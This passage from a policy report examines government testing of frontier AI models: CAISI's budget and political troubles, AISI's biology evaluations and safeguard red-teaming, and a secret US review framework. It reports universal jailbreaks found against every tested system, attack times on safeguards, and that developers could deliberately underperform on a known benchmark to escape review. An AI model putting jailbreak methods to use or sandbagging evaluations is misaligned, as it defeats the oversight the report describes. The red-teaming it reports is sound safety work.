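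The price could be too high, because CAISI spends part of its budget on other work, such as writing security guidelines, studying foreign models and advising other agencies. It could also understate the government's full cost, because the Energy Department and the NSA presumably pay their own specialists. The price will change as staff reuse automated tests, or as models become capable enough to need longer ones.

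Even so, the table shows how tight CAISI's budget was when it went from two partners to five. Running 12 evaluations a year for each partner would cost about $25 million, well over what the centre has. Unless it found cheaper methods or borrowed more people from other agencies, each partner must now be getting less attention than OpenAI and Anthropic got before.

### Directors, reports and the White House

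CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was filling in.

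During the same months, the administration restricted what CAISI could publish. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Trump's new executive order, which gives the NSA a leading role in a classified test of cyber abilities. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

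In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help both researchers and American companies. Despite the reported order to stop publishing, CAISI later released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in mid-June. Officials may have exempted Chinese models because their developers have no agreement with CAISI that could require confidentiality. If so, the public will keep learning about the faults of foreign models but very little about those of American ones.

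In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or withhold findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Both could happen, and a larger budget would not make the centre's findings more independent.

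CAISI's findings appear to have carried little weight even before this change. When the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic had to take it offline. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

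### Too few testers, or chosen favourites

The budget largely explains why the list of partners is short. The office can afford about 24 evaluations a year, so it has good reason to use them on the companies with the strongest models. The list does not appear to be a reward for political allies, since the administration renewed Anthropic's agreement even though it had designated the company a supply chain risk and, according to Transformer, pushed out a director partly over ties to it. Meta was not on the list in June because it had not yet signed an agreement, though officials wanted it to.

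Scarcity explains the timing of Google's agreement less well. Google was already among the leading developers in 2024, so a centre that simply started with the strongest models would have wanted to include Google from the beginning. Google may have preferred to wait, or may have cooperated informally. If CAISI was testing Google's models without a public agreement, the figure of 12 evaluations per partner is too high.

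Lack of money also does not explain why CAISI has no criteria or application route, because publishing a rule costs almost nothing. A company is better off waiting in a queue than not knowing whether one exists. Without a rule, developers whom officials already know have the advantage, even if nobody intends it. Some of that familiarity is hard to avoid, because most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. For example, Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety in July, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

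CAISI's small budget is a political choice, so the large developers' positions on it matter. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI with more money. A company that wanted to keep rivals out of the programme would have little reason to ask for this, since more money would let the centre test more developers. The money would also get OpenAI more attention from government specialists, and the request would look less generous if a government test ever became a condition of doing business. On present evidence, scarce resources are the main reason the list of developers is short, and the lack of rules makes that scarcity harder on newcomers.

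### What a secret test is worth

Partners value the agreements partly because they build trust. When Microsoft signed, its executive Natasha Crampton said that rigorous testing was "essential to building trust and confidence" in advanced AI, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But knowing that the government tested a model, without knowing the result, tells a buyer little about the model.

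Suppose that half of all new models have adequate safeguards, and that a test passes 90 percent of the adequate models and wrongly passes 20 percent of the inadequate ones. If the government publishes a pass, a buyer should raise their estimate of the chance that the model is adequate from 50 percent to about 82 percent (0.45 out of 0.55). If the government publishes nothing and developers ignore bad results, the estimate should stay at 50 percent, because developers can advertise both adequate and inadequate models as "tested by the US government".

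Buyers can learn a lot from the mere fact that a model was tested if developers fix the problems the test finds. If half of all models are inadequate before testing, the test catches 80 percent of those, and developers repair every model that fails before releasing it, then 90 percent of tested models end up adequate. If only half of those developers make the repair, the figure is 70 percent. The credibility of a secret test therefore depends on what partners do when their models fail, which outsiders seldom see.

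There is little public evidence of what CAISI's tests have found. Developers publish system cards describing their models' abilities and risks. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Perhaps CAISI's findings were secret, or its tests measured dangerous abilities more than faults in safeguards. Companies may also have fixed problems without saying who found them. But a buyer cannot tell whether any of this happened, and has little reason to trust a developer more because CAISI tested its models.

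A buyer can also learn something from a developer's willingness to be tested, since a company with a great deal to hide might not give government specialists a version of its model without safeguards. This evidence would be stronger if every developer had the same chance to be tested. A small company may be absent only because CAISI never approached it, and a careful buyer should not count that against the company.

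The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes its crash-test results, so car buyers can look up how a model performed. CAISI could publish less than that and still help, for example by saying whether a developer had fixed the problems that testers found. This would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon. But readers would have to trust that the White House had not edited what CAISI published, which is harder when the centre has an acting director and an informal channel to the president's staff.

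Signatories of the September accord, including Meta, are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which may give them another way to vouch for their models (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If the auditors publish their findings, a buyer may learn more from a private audit than from a government test. Smaller developers could also hire auditors, if they can afford them, without waiting for a government invitation. But private auditors would not have access to the weapons laboratories that CAISI works with through TRAINS.

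## Government testing of biological safeguards

CAISI publishes little about how it tests models for biological weapons risk. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has explained its tests in some detail, and two developers have described how they benefited from them. Britain set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, which led to joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year. AISI has since expanded from measuring what models know about biology to helping companies repair the safeguards that stop their models from sharing dangerous parts of that knowledge. This help makes a developer's product safer, so it matters which developers can get it.

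### Who does the testing

AISI has roughly 100 employees, who came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its chemistry and biology team passes its findings directly to leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

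The institute can also call on government scientists. When the government renamed it, officials said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, which studies chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down. AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret, so outsiders can't tell how much these scientists contribute.

For most of its published results, AISI gave its questions to people with doctorates in biology or chemistry, or equivalent experience, and used their scores as a baseline for the models.

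### What the models know

AISI first tests what models know. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry, on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. Human experts scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). In relative terms, models scored about 40 percent below the biology experts in 2022, first beat them in early 2024, and scored up to 60 percent above them by 2025, when the best model got about 61 percent of the marks.

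The next test asks a model to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other AI models grade each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. AISI checked the grading by having some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024. A model writes one in seconds, compared with several hours for a human expert.

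Experiments often fail, so AISI also tests whether a model can work out what went wrong. Human experts scored 44 percent on the biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models scored a little over 80 percent. Every frontier model AISI was testing at the time beat the experts. In mid-2025, a model also beat them for the first time on questions about photographs like those a beginner might take of a puzzling dish of bacteria.

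The models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to design a whole plasmid without help. AISI relies on AI models to mark many of the answers and is still working out how to check their marking. A larger uncertainty is whether good written answers help someone with no laboratory experience do lab work.

### Whether the advice helps a beginner

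AISI tried to measure this uplift directly in a study where people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9.

Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If 20 out of 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, so about 54 out of 100 would succeed with the model. If only 5 out of 100 succeeded with the internet alone, about 20 would succeed with the model. Either would be a large gain, but only in writing instructions.

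AISI has also tested novices in a laboratory. It reported that the novices could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model caused the success, because more motivated participants may both use the model more and work harder. AISI said it aimed to publish more of these results.

Active Site, a private research group, has published a more detailed trial. In 2025 it randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone, and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks modelled on the recovery of a virus. According to its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks, the most demanding measure. There were modest signs that the models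 helped in other ways, such as fewer attempts per task.

That result reassured people who believe that the main barrier is laboratory skill that nobody can learn from text. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21 percent) made the right product. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began the final attempt with the right fragments and method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 percent.

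Much of the apparent clumsiness therefore came from wrong choices made before the work began, often on bad advice from the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, and they expect new trials to find more uplift, so even a careful trial can be out of date by the time its results are analysed.

The American government has tried the same approach on a smaller scale. In a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience and asked them to put a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria. One group had an AI reasoning model and the other had only the internet. The researchers warned that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

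Developers now face the same uncertainty when they judge their own models. In its 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If that is right, preventing such help now depends heavily on whether the safeguards work.

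### Attacking the safeguards

AISI's staff test safeguards by posing as attackers and trying to make a model answer requests that its developer forbids. A successful attack is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

However, when AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, the later one's biological safeguards took more effort to break. An expert needed 10 minutes to break those of the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The comparison covers only two systems, and the attackers were specialists. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. A jailbroken model may also give wrong answers, so a successful attack doesn't by itself show that anyone could build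 a weapon.

Progress was also uneven, as some recent systems still fell to simple, widely known attacks and safeguards were usually weaker outside biology. AISI found almost no connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and money a developer puts into them.

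That conclusion means smaller developers cannot count on their safeguards improving as their models do, and they may not employ specialists to try to break those safeguards. Expert help would be worth more to them than to a large developer with a safeguards department.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic received

Government help with testing biological safeguards has gone to large developers, as far as the public record shows. In May 2025, AISI began attacking the biological safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations. OpenAI switched off its system for banning abusive accounts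 so that bans would not interrupt the testers.

The AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its classifiers. AISI then tested again. By the end, AISI judged the full set of safeguards to be substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack had become difficult, and anyone trying to develop one would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the account.

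CAISI worked with OpenAI over the same summer, but on the security of ChatGPT Agent. It found two weaknesses that a skilled attacker could have used against the product's users, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Both institutes tested Anthropic's biological safeguards by attacking several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained from written rules, before and after their release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the testers models with protection ranging from none to full, along with design documents and the classifiers' live scores. Anthropic fixed specific weaknesses and restructured the whole safeguard in response to one finding. The teams were in contact daily during critical periods.

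Both accounts were published on the same day by companies with an interest in appearing open to scrutiny. They are still more informative than a bare statement that a government tested a model, because they describe what changed. The government's contribution to the improvement is harder to judge, because OpenAI also drew on more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and the government testers' unusual access let them find some faults that ordinary attackers would have struggled to reach. Neither company mentioned a finding that delayed a release.

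The developers spent engineers' time on the work and trusted the testers with design documents that would have given attackers a guide if they had leaked. In return, they got months of work from people who understood both biology and attacks on AI systems. AISI said one purpose of the work was to "help leading developers strengthen the security of their systems".

### How the institute chooses

AISI did not at first name the developers it tested. In May 2024 it published results for five models from "major labs", which it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024). By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It has worked openly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it reached an agreement with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

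The institute has published a rough rule for choosing which models to test. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it concentrated on frontier models that were "most likely to be deployed in high-stakes applications", and tested open models where they showed how quickly abilities spread. This is more than CAISI has published, but the rule doesn't give small developers a score to aim for or a right to be tested.

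AISI has tested models from outside the United States, mainly Chinese ones. In July 2026 AISI published results on the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and worked with CAISI to assess Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone can download the first two, so AISI could test them without a partnership. Tests like these inform governments and the public, but they do not give the developer months of help before release.

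Small organisations have worked with AISI on research. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, partnered with AISI in February 2026 to study the security and social effects of the company's technology. The non-profit developer EleutherAI did work closer to weapons risk, studying with AISI and the University of Oxford whether leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data would make the model safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on several models trained on filtered text, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. According to AISI, filtering was more than ten times as effective as safeguards added after training at resisting attempts to retrain the model for harm.

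This is more useful than the repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic for a developer that publishes its model's weights. Users can remove the filters from a downloaded model, and the developer can't recall it to fix a fault. A model trained on filtered data has less harmful knowledge to unlock, and any developer can copy the method from the paper. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering also worked on specialised protein models, but that further training could sometimes undo the effect.

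Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's budget, yet its main partners are nearly the same companies, which suggests that a lack of money is not the only reason for the short list. Testing these companies first makes sense because their models are the strongest. But AISI has found that the strength of a model's safeguards depends on how much effort its developer puts into them, so a few weeks with a less careful developer might prevent more harm than more testing with one whose safeguards are already strong. Some less careful developers may not want the help, and AISI cannot compel them to accept it.

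### Access by permission of Washington

AISI's access depends on American companies and, as became clear in September 2026, on the American government. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without letting AISI test it first. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

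Two weeks later, the reason became clearer. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. An official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This does not explain everything, because the previous model, Mythos 5, was also restricted to selected American organisations, yet AISI had tested it (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

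On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A testing body that depends on such access can't easily risk offending the companies or their government.

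Britain then deepened its reliance on the same companies. On 24 October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccine development. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will contribute £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and scientists who build their tools on a company's models may keep using those models.

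The new lab is separate from AISI and will not test the companies' safeguards, but it shows what kind of contribution can help a company become a partner. No small developer could match those credits, though Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to the life sciences, became a partner by offering its specialised biology models and expertise.

### Buying the tests elsewhere

A developer that AISI does not choose can still get much of this testing from private bodies. SecureBio helped AISI build one of its biology evaluations, which measures whether AI agents can recreate specialised biological tools from limited information. RAND assessed whether AI agents can choose and use such tools in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues). Large developers also use private testers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026)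 describes a test by Sequitur Research in which OpenAI's model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

Some private testing is free for the developer. The security company Gray Swan attacks the biological safeguards of 54 models and publishes the results. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to break the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2 percent chance of success. A small company could use such a ranking to see how its models compare, though it would still have to find and fix the faults itself. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, but withholds its most sensitive questions.

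Private testers complain about poor access to models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, and that they often shared a connection with strict usage limits. A former researcher at the testing organisation METR said that evaluators had to stay on the companies' "good side". A small developer that hired the testers itself could mostly avoid these problems by giving them the unprotected model and as much time as they needed.

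Cost would be a greater obstacle, especially for laboratory trials. If each of Active Site's 153 participants had worked ten hours a week for eight weeks at $20 an hour, their time would have cost about $245,000, not counting supervision, equipment or laboratory space. Few start-ups would pay that for every new model. They may not need to, because a trial that found little uplift from a stronger model is also evidence about a weaker one. A small developer could use cheap question tests to compare its model with those in published trials, and pay for a new trial only if its model scored higher.

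Private testers would still lack the government's intelligence about actual attackers, but they do get some official knowledge. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a chemistry benchmark under a research agreement with CAISI. Sehwag (2026) says in *Introducing DualChem* that US government specialists helped decide what the benchmark should cover. Any developer that uses it benefits indirectly from their advice.

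A small developer would also find it harder to convince others that its safeguards work, because it would be paying its tester, whereas AISI had no fee at stake when it judged that OpenAI's safeguards had improved. The developer could narrow this gap in credibility by letting the tester publish all its findings, including any remaining faults.

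## The unpublished US framework for vetting frontier models

CAISI and Britain's AISI test models under agreements with individual companies. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a common voluntary procedure for reviewing the most capable American models before release. Officials finished the procedure on time and described it to a group of invited companies, but declined to publish it. A smaller developer therefore can't read the rules the government uses to review its largest competitors.

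### What the order covers

The order was a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first refused to release publicly because it was so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. The order's testing provisions cover only cyber abilities. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons remain the responsibility of CAISI, the NNSA and the agencies that help them.

Section 3(a) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for advanced cyber abilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Officials share assessments with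 developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn how its model scored.

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" together. These are organisations, such as banks or power companies, that receive the model early so they can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

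Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as ending when the public gets it. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. If they had it for two weeks, the public could wait 44 days after the government received it. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

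Clause (c) rules out reading the section as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute anyway. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that a compulsory system would still need the benchmark, because a regulator has to be able to measure when a model has become dangerous.

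Like most executive orders, this one creates no rights enforceable in court, so a small developer that asked whether its model was covered and never received an answer could not sue under it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order also brings no new money, and participating companies can expect closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies, but also more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results.

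### The June export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

The department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to both models, citing a reported jailbreak (*White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*, 2026). Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit suing the government over the framework, states in its complaint that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic took both models offline everywhere, presumably because it could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time.

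The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit. A list of controlled items could in principle have included the models themselves, but the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department had withdrawn in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud provider, rather than a formal test.

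The government first restored Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted partners, without publishing their names or its reasons for choosing them. On 30 June, 18 days after the original directive, it lifted the controls on both models.

OpenAI had a milder experience. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. The general launch followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

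Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of Trump, and nobody outside OpenAI can know whether the company would have agreed without that example. But the two cases show why a developer would prefer to settle the government's concerns before a launch. Anthropic's customers lost models they were already using, without notice, while OpenAI's customers only had to wait. A company that officials consult early can plan for a delay, an advantage over one that learns of the concerns from a ninety-minute order.

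Anthropic's closeness to the government did not protect it from the June order, just as it had not protected the company in February, when the dispute over military uses of Claude broke out. That dispute was still going on, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the order was motivated by safety or by hostility to the company. Any developer with a model as strong as Mythos might have drawn the same attention, but only a company with government contracts could have been in that dispute.

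### What invited companies learned

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. The document is not classified, but an official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's complaint. Officials went through it with companies the next day. Semafor reported that they also promised a public event to promote the framework, though they would not release it.

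Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who used it and limited access for the developer's own employees.

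The reported definition is narrower than the order in one respect. It would exempt a model that anyone could download, even if that model scored as well as a closed one on the cyber benchmark, which determines coverage under the order. Testing before release would be more useful for downloadable models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall a downloadable model once it is out.

The administration may have had political reasons for exempting open models. The companies that publish the strongest ones are mostly Chinese and unlikely to volunteer for an American review. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If Chan is right, officials meant the exemption to help the rivals of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

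The vague definition works in favour of those three companies. Wu (2026), writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argued that the standard would in practice emerge from continuing negotiation between the three companies and the government. Other companies could prepare for a written standard, however strict, but not for one that officials and their competitors are still working out in private.

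There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape coverage. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as how to request a review, how long each step takes and who decides. Protect Democracy is asking only for this unclassified part. It filed requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued on 1 September after receiving no documents. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even who had access to it.

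### Who was in the room

Accounts of the 4 August meetings differ on how many smaller companies took part. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported more than ten companies. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a person familiar with the process who said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework, and Semafor also described the audience as a handful of firms. In September, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations.

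These accounts may all be partly right. Axios described several staff-level meetings that day, so different sources may have attended different ones. A group of a dozen companies could also include a few smaller ones while leaving out almost all the others. Without a published list, nobody can settle how broad the consultation was.

Even on Forlini's account, officials decided whom to invite, and no company could apply. The leaders of large companies also had access to officials outside the meetings. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss details of the tests and OpenAI's coming models. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and supports open models, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick that same week, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under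 wraps* (2026). So officials did hear from an advocate of open models, but he led one of the largest companies in the world.

### The complaint about "government-approved" models

Critics of the framework object to its secrecy and its exclusion of open-weight models. The secrecy mainly hurts small companies that build closed models and are approaching the frontier, because they do not know what the government will expect of them. Semafor reported that people in the industry worry companies without a briefing might decline a review because they know too little about it. Publishing the procedure would solve most of this problem.

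Publishing the framework would not help open-weight developers if it excludes their models. Nolan reports that these developers and smaller laboratories fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". For example, a cautious hospital purchasing manager choosing between two models of similar quality may well pick the closed one because its seller can say that federal officials examined it before release and the open-weight developer cannot. This could happen even though the government has published no finding about either model.

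A manager who took the designation as a certificate of quality would be misreading the review. A model becomes covered because it is good at hacking, so the designation is closer to a warning. Still, buyers often rely on simple signals, and a developer has no reason to correct a misunderstanding that helps it. The misunderstanding would matter most in sales to the government, where agencies could gradually come to expect bidders to have been through the review.

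Others reply that exclusion benefits developers who are trying to catch up, because they avoid the burden of review. The size of that benefit depends on how quickly models go out of date. Suppose two companies finish equally strong models on the same day. One publishes its weights at once. The other first gives the government 30 days with its model and then trusted partners 14, so it reaches the market 44 days later. If a leading model stays ahead for about 90 days, the review takes up nearly half of that time. A 13-day delay, like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, would take up about a seventh.

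The closed developer's employees would also have limited access to the company's own model during the review. That could hurt the company more than the delayed sales if its engineers rely on their newest model to build the next one. It would also have to pay for secure storage and detailed record-keeping.

This reply is convincing for an open-weight developer whose customers care mainly about price and quality. It is weaker for one that sells to banks, hospitals or public agencies, which may come to expect a review that the developer cannot obtain. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. The reply also doesn't help small closed developers, which may have to bear the full burden once their models are strong enough, with less warning than their larger rivals had.

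There is little evidence so far that customers are choosing closed models because of the review, as smaller developers fear. Nolan's article does not identify a customer who did so, and the complaint has been made public mostly by unnamed sources and advocacy groups. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, but none was a well-known AI developer. They accepted that some parts of the framework might need to stay confidential. The Next Web covered the letter under a headline that called the secret framework an "incumbent advantage" (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

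The choice of trusted partners could also give some companies that use AI models an advantage over others. If a small security firm gets a model like Mythos a month before its rival, it can find software flaws that the rival will miss, and win the rival's clients. The order's purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, and its examples of organisations that should get access to such tools include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But Protect Democracy argues that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way of becoming trusted partners. Because the AI developer helps to choose the partners, it could also favour its biggest customers without outsiders knowing.

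### The NSA's two roles

The Federation of American Scientists criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It argues that without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise could catch an error. A threshold that is too low would burden developers of harmless models, and one that is too high would let dangerous models through. The public couldn't see either mistake because the benchmark is classified.

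The order's wording is less definite than this criticism suggests. It clearly lets the director decide the threshold. For individual models, it provides only that developers may "engage the Federal Government" to determine whether a model is covered. The reported framework also spreads the review among several officials. But the threshold largely determines which models are covered, and the NSA has more expertise in hacking than most of the other agencies involved, so its view would probably prevail.

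The federation proposes that Federally Funded Research and Development Centers do the checking. These independent, non-profit institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have cleared staff, secure buildings and experience with the agencies that run the benchmark. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services that agencies want to use. The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

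This would help considerably in catching technical mistakes. It would do less against political pressure, because the research centres depend on the government for their income, and several work mainly for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. It would not have prevented the June shutdown, because Commerce acted under export law, outside the framework, and could do so again whatever an assessor concluded. Published criteria for trusted partners would probably help smaller companies more than the assessors would, because a company could see in advance whether it qualified.

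### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike the framework, the two-page accord is public, because Trump posted it online, and it covers more than hacking. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for risks including biosecurity, chemical and cybersecurity threats.

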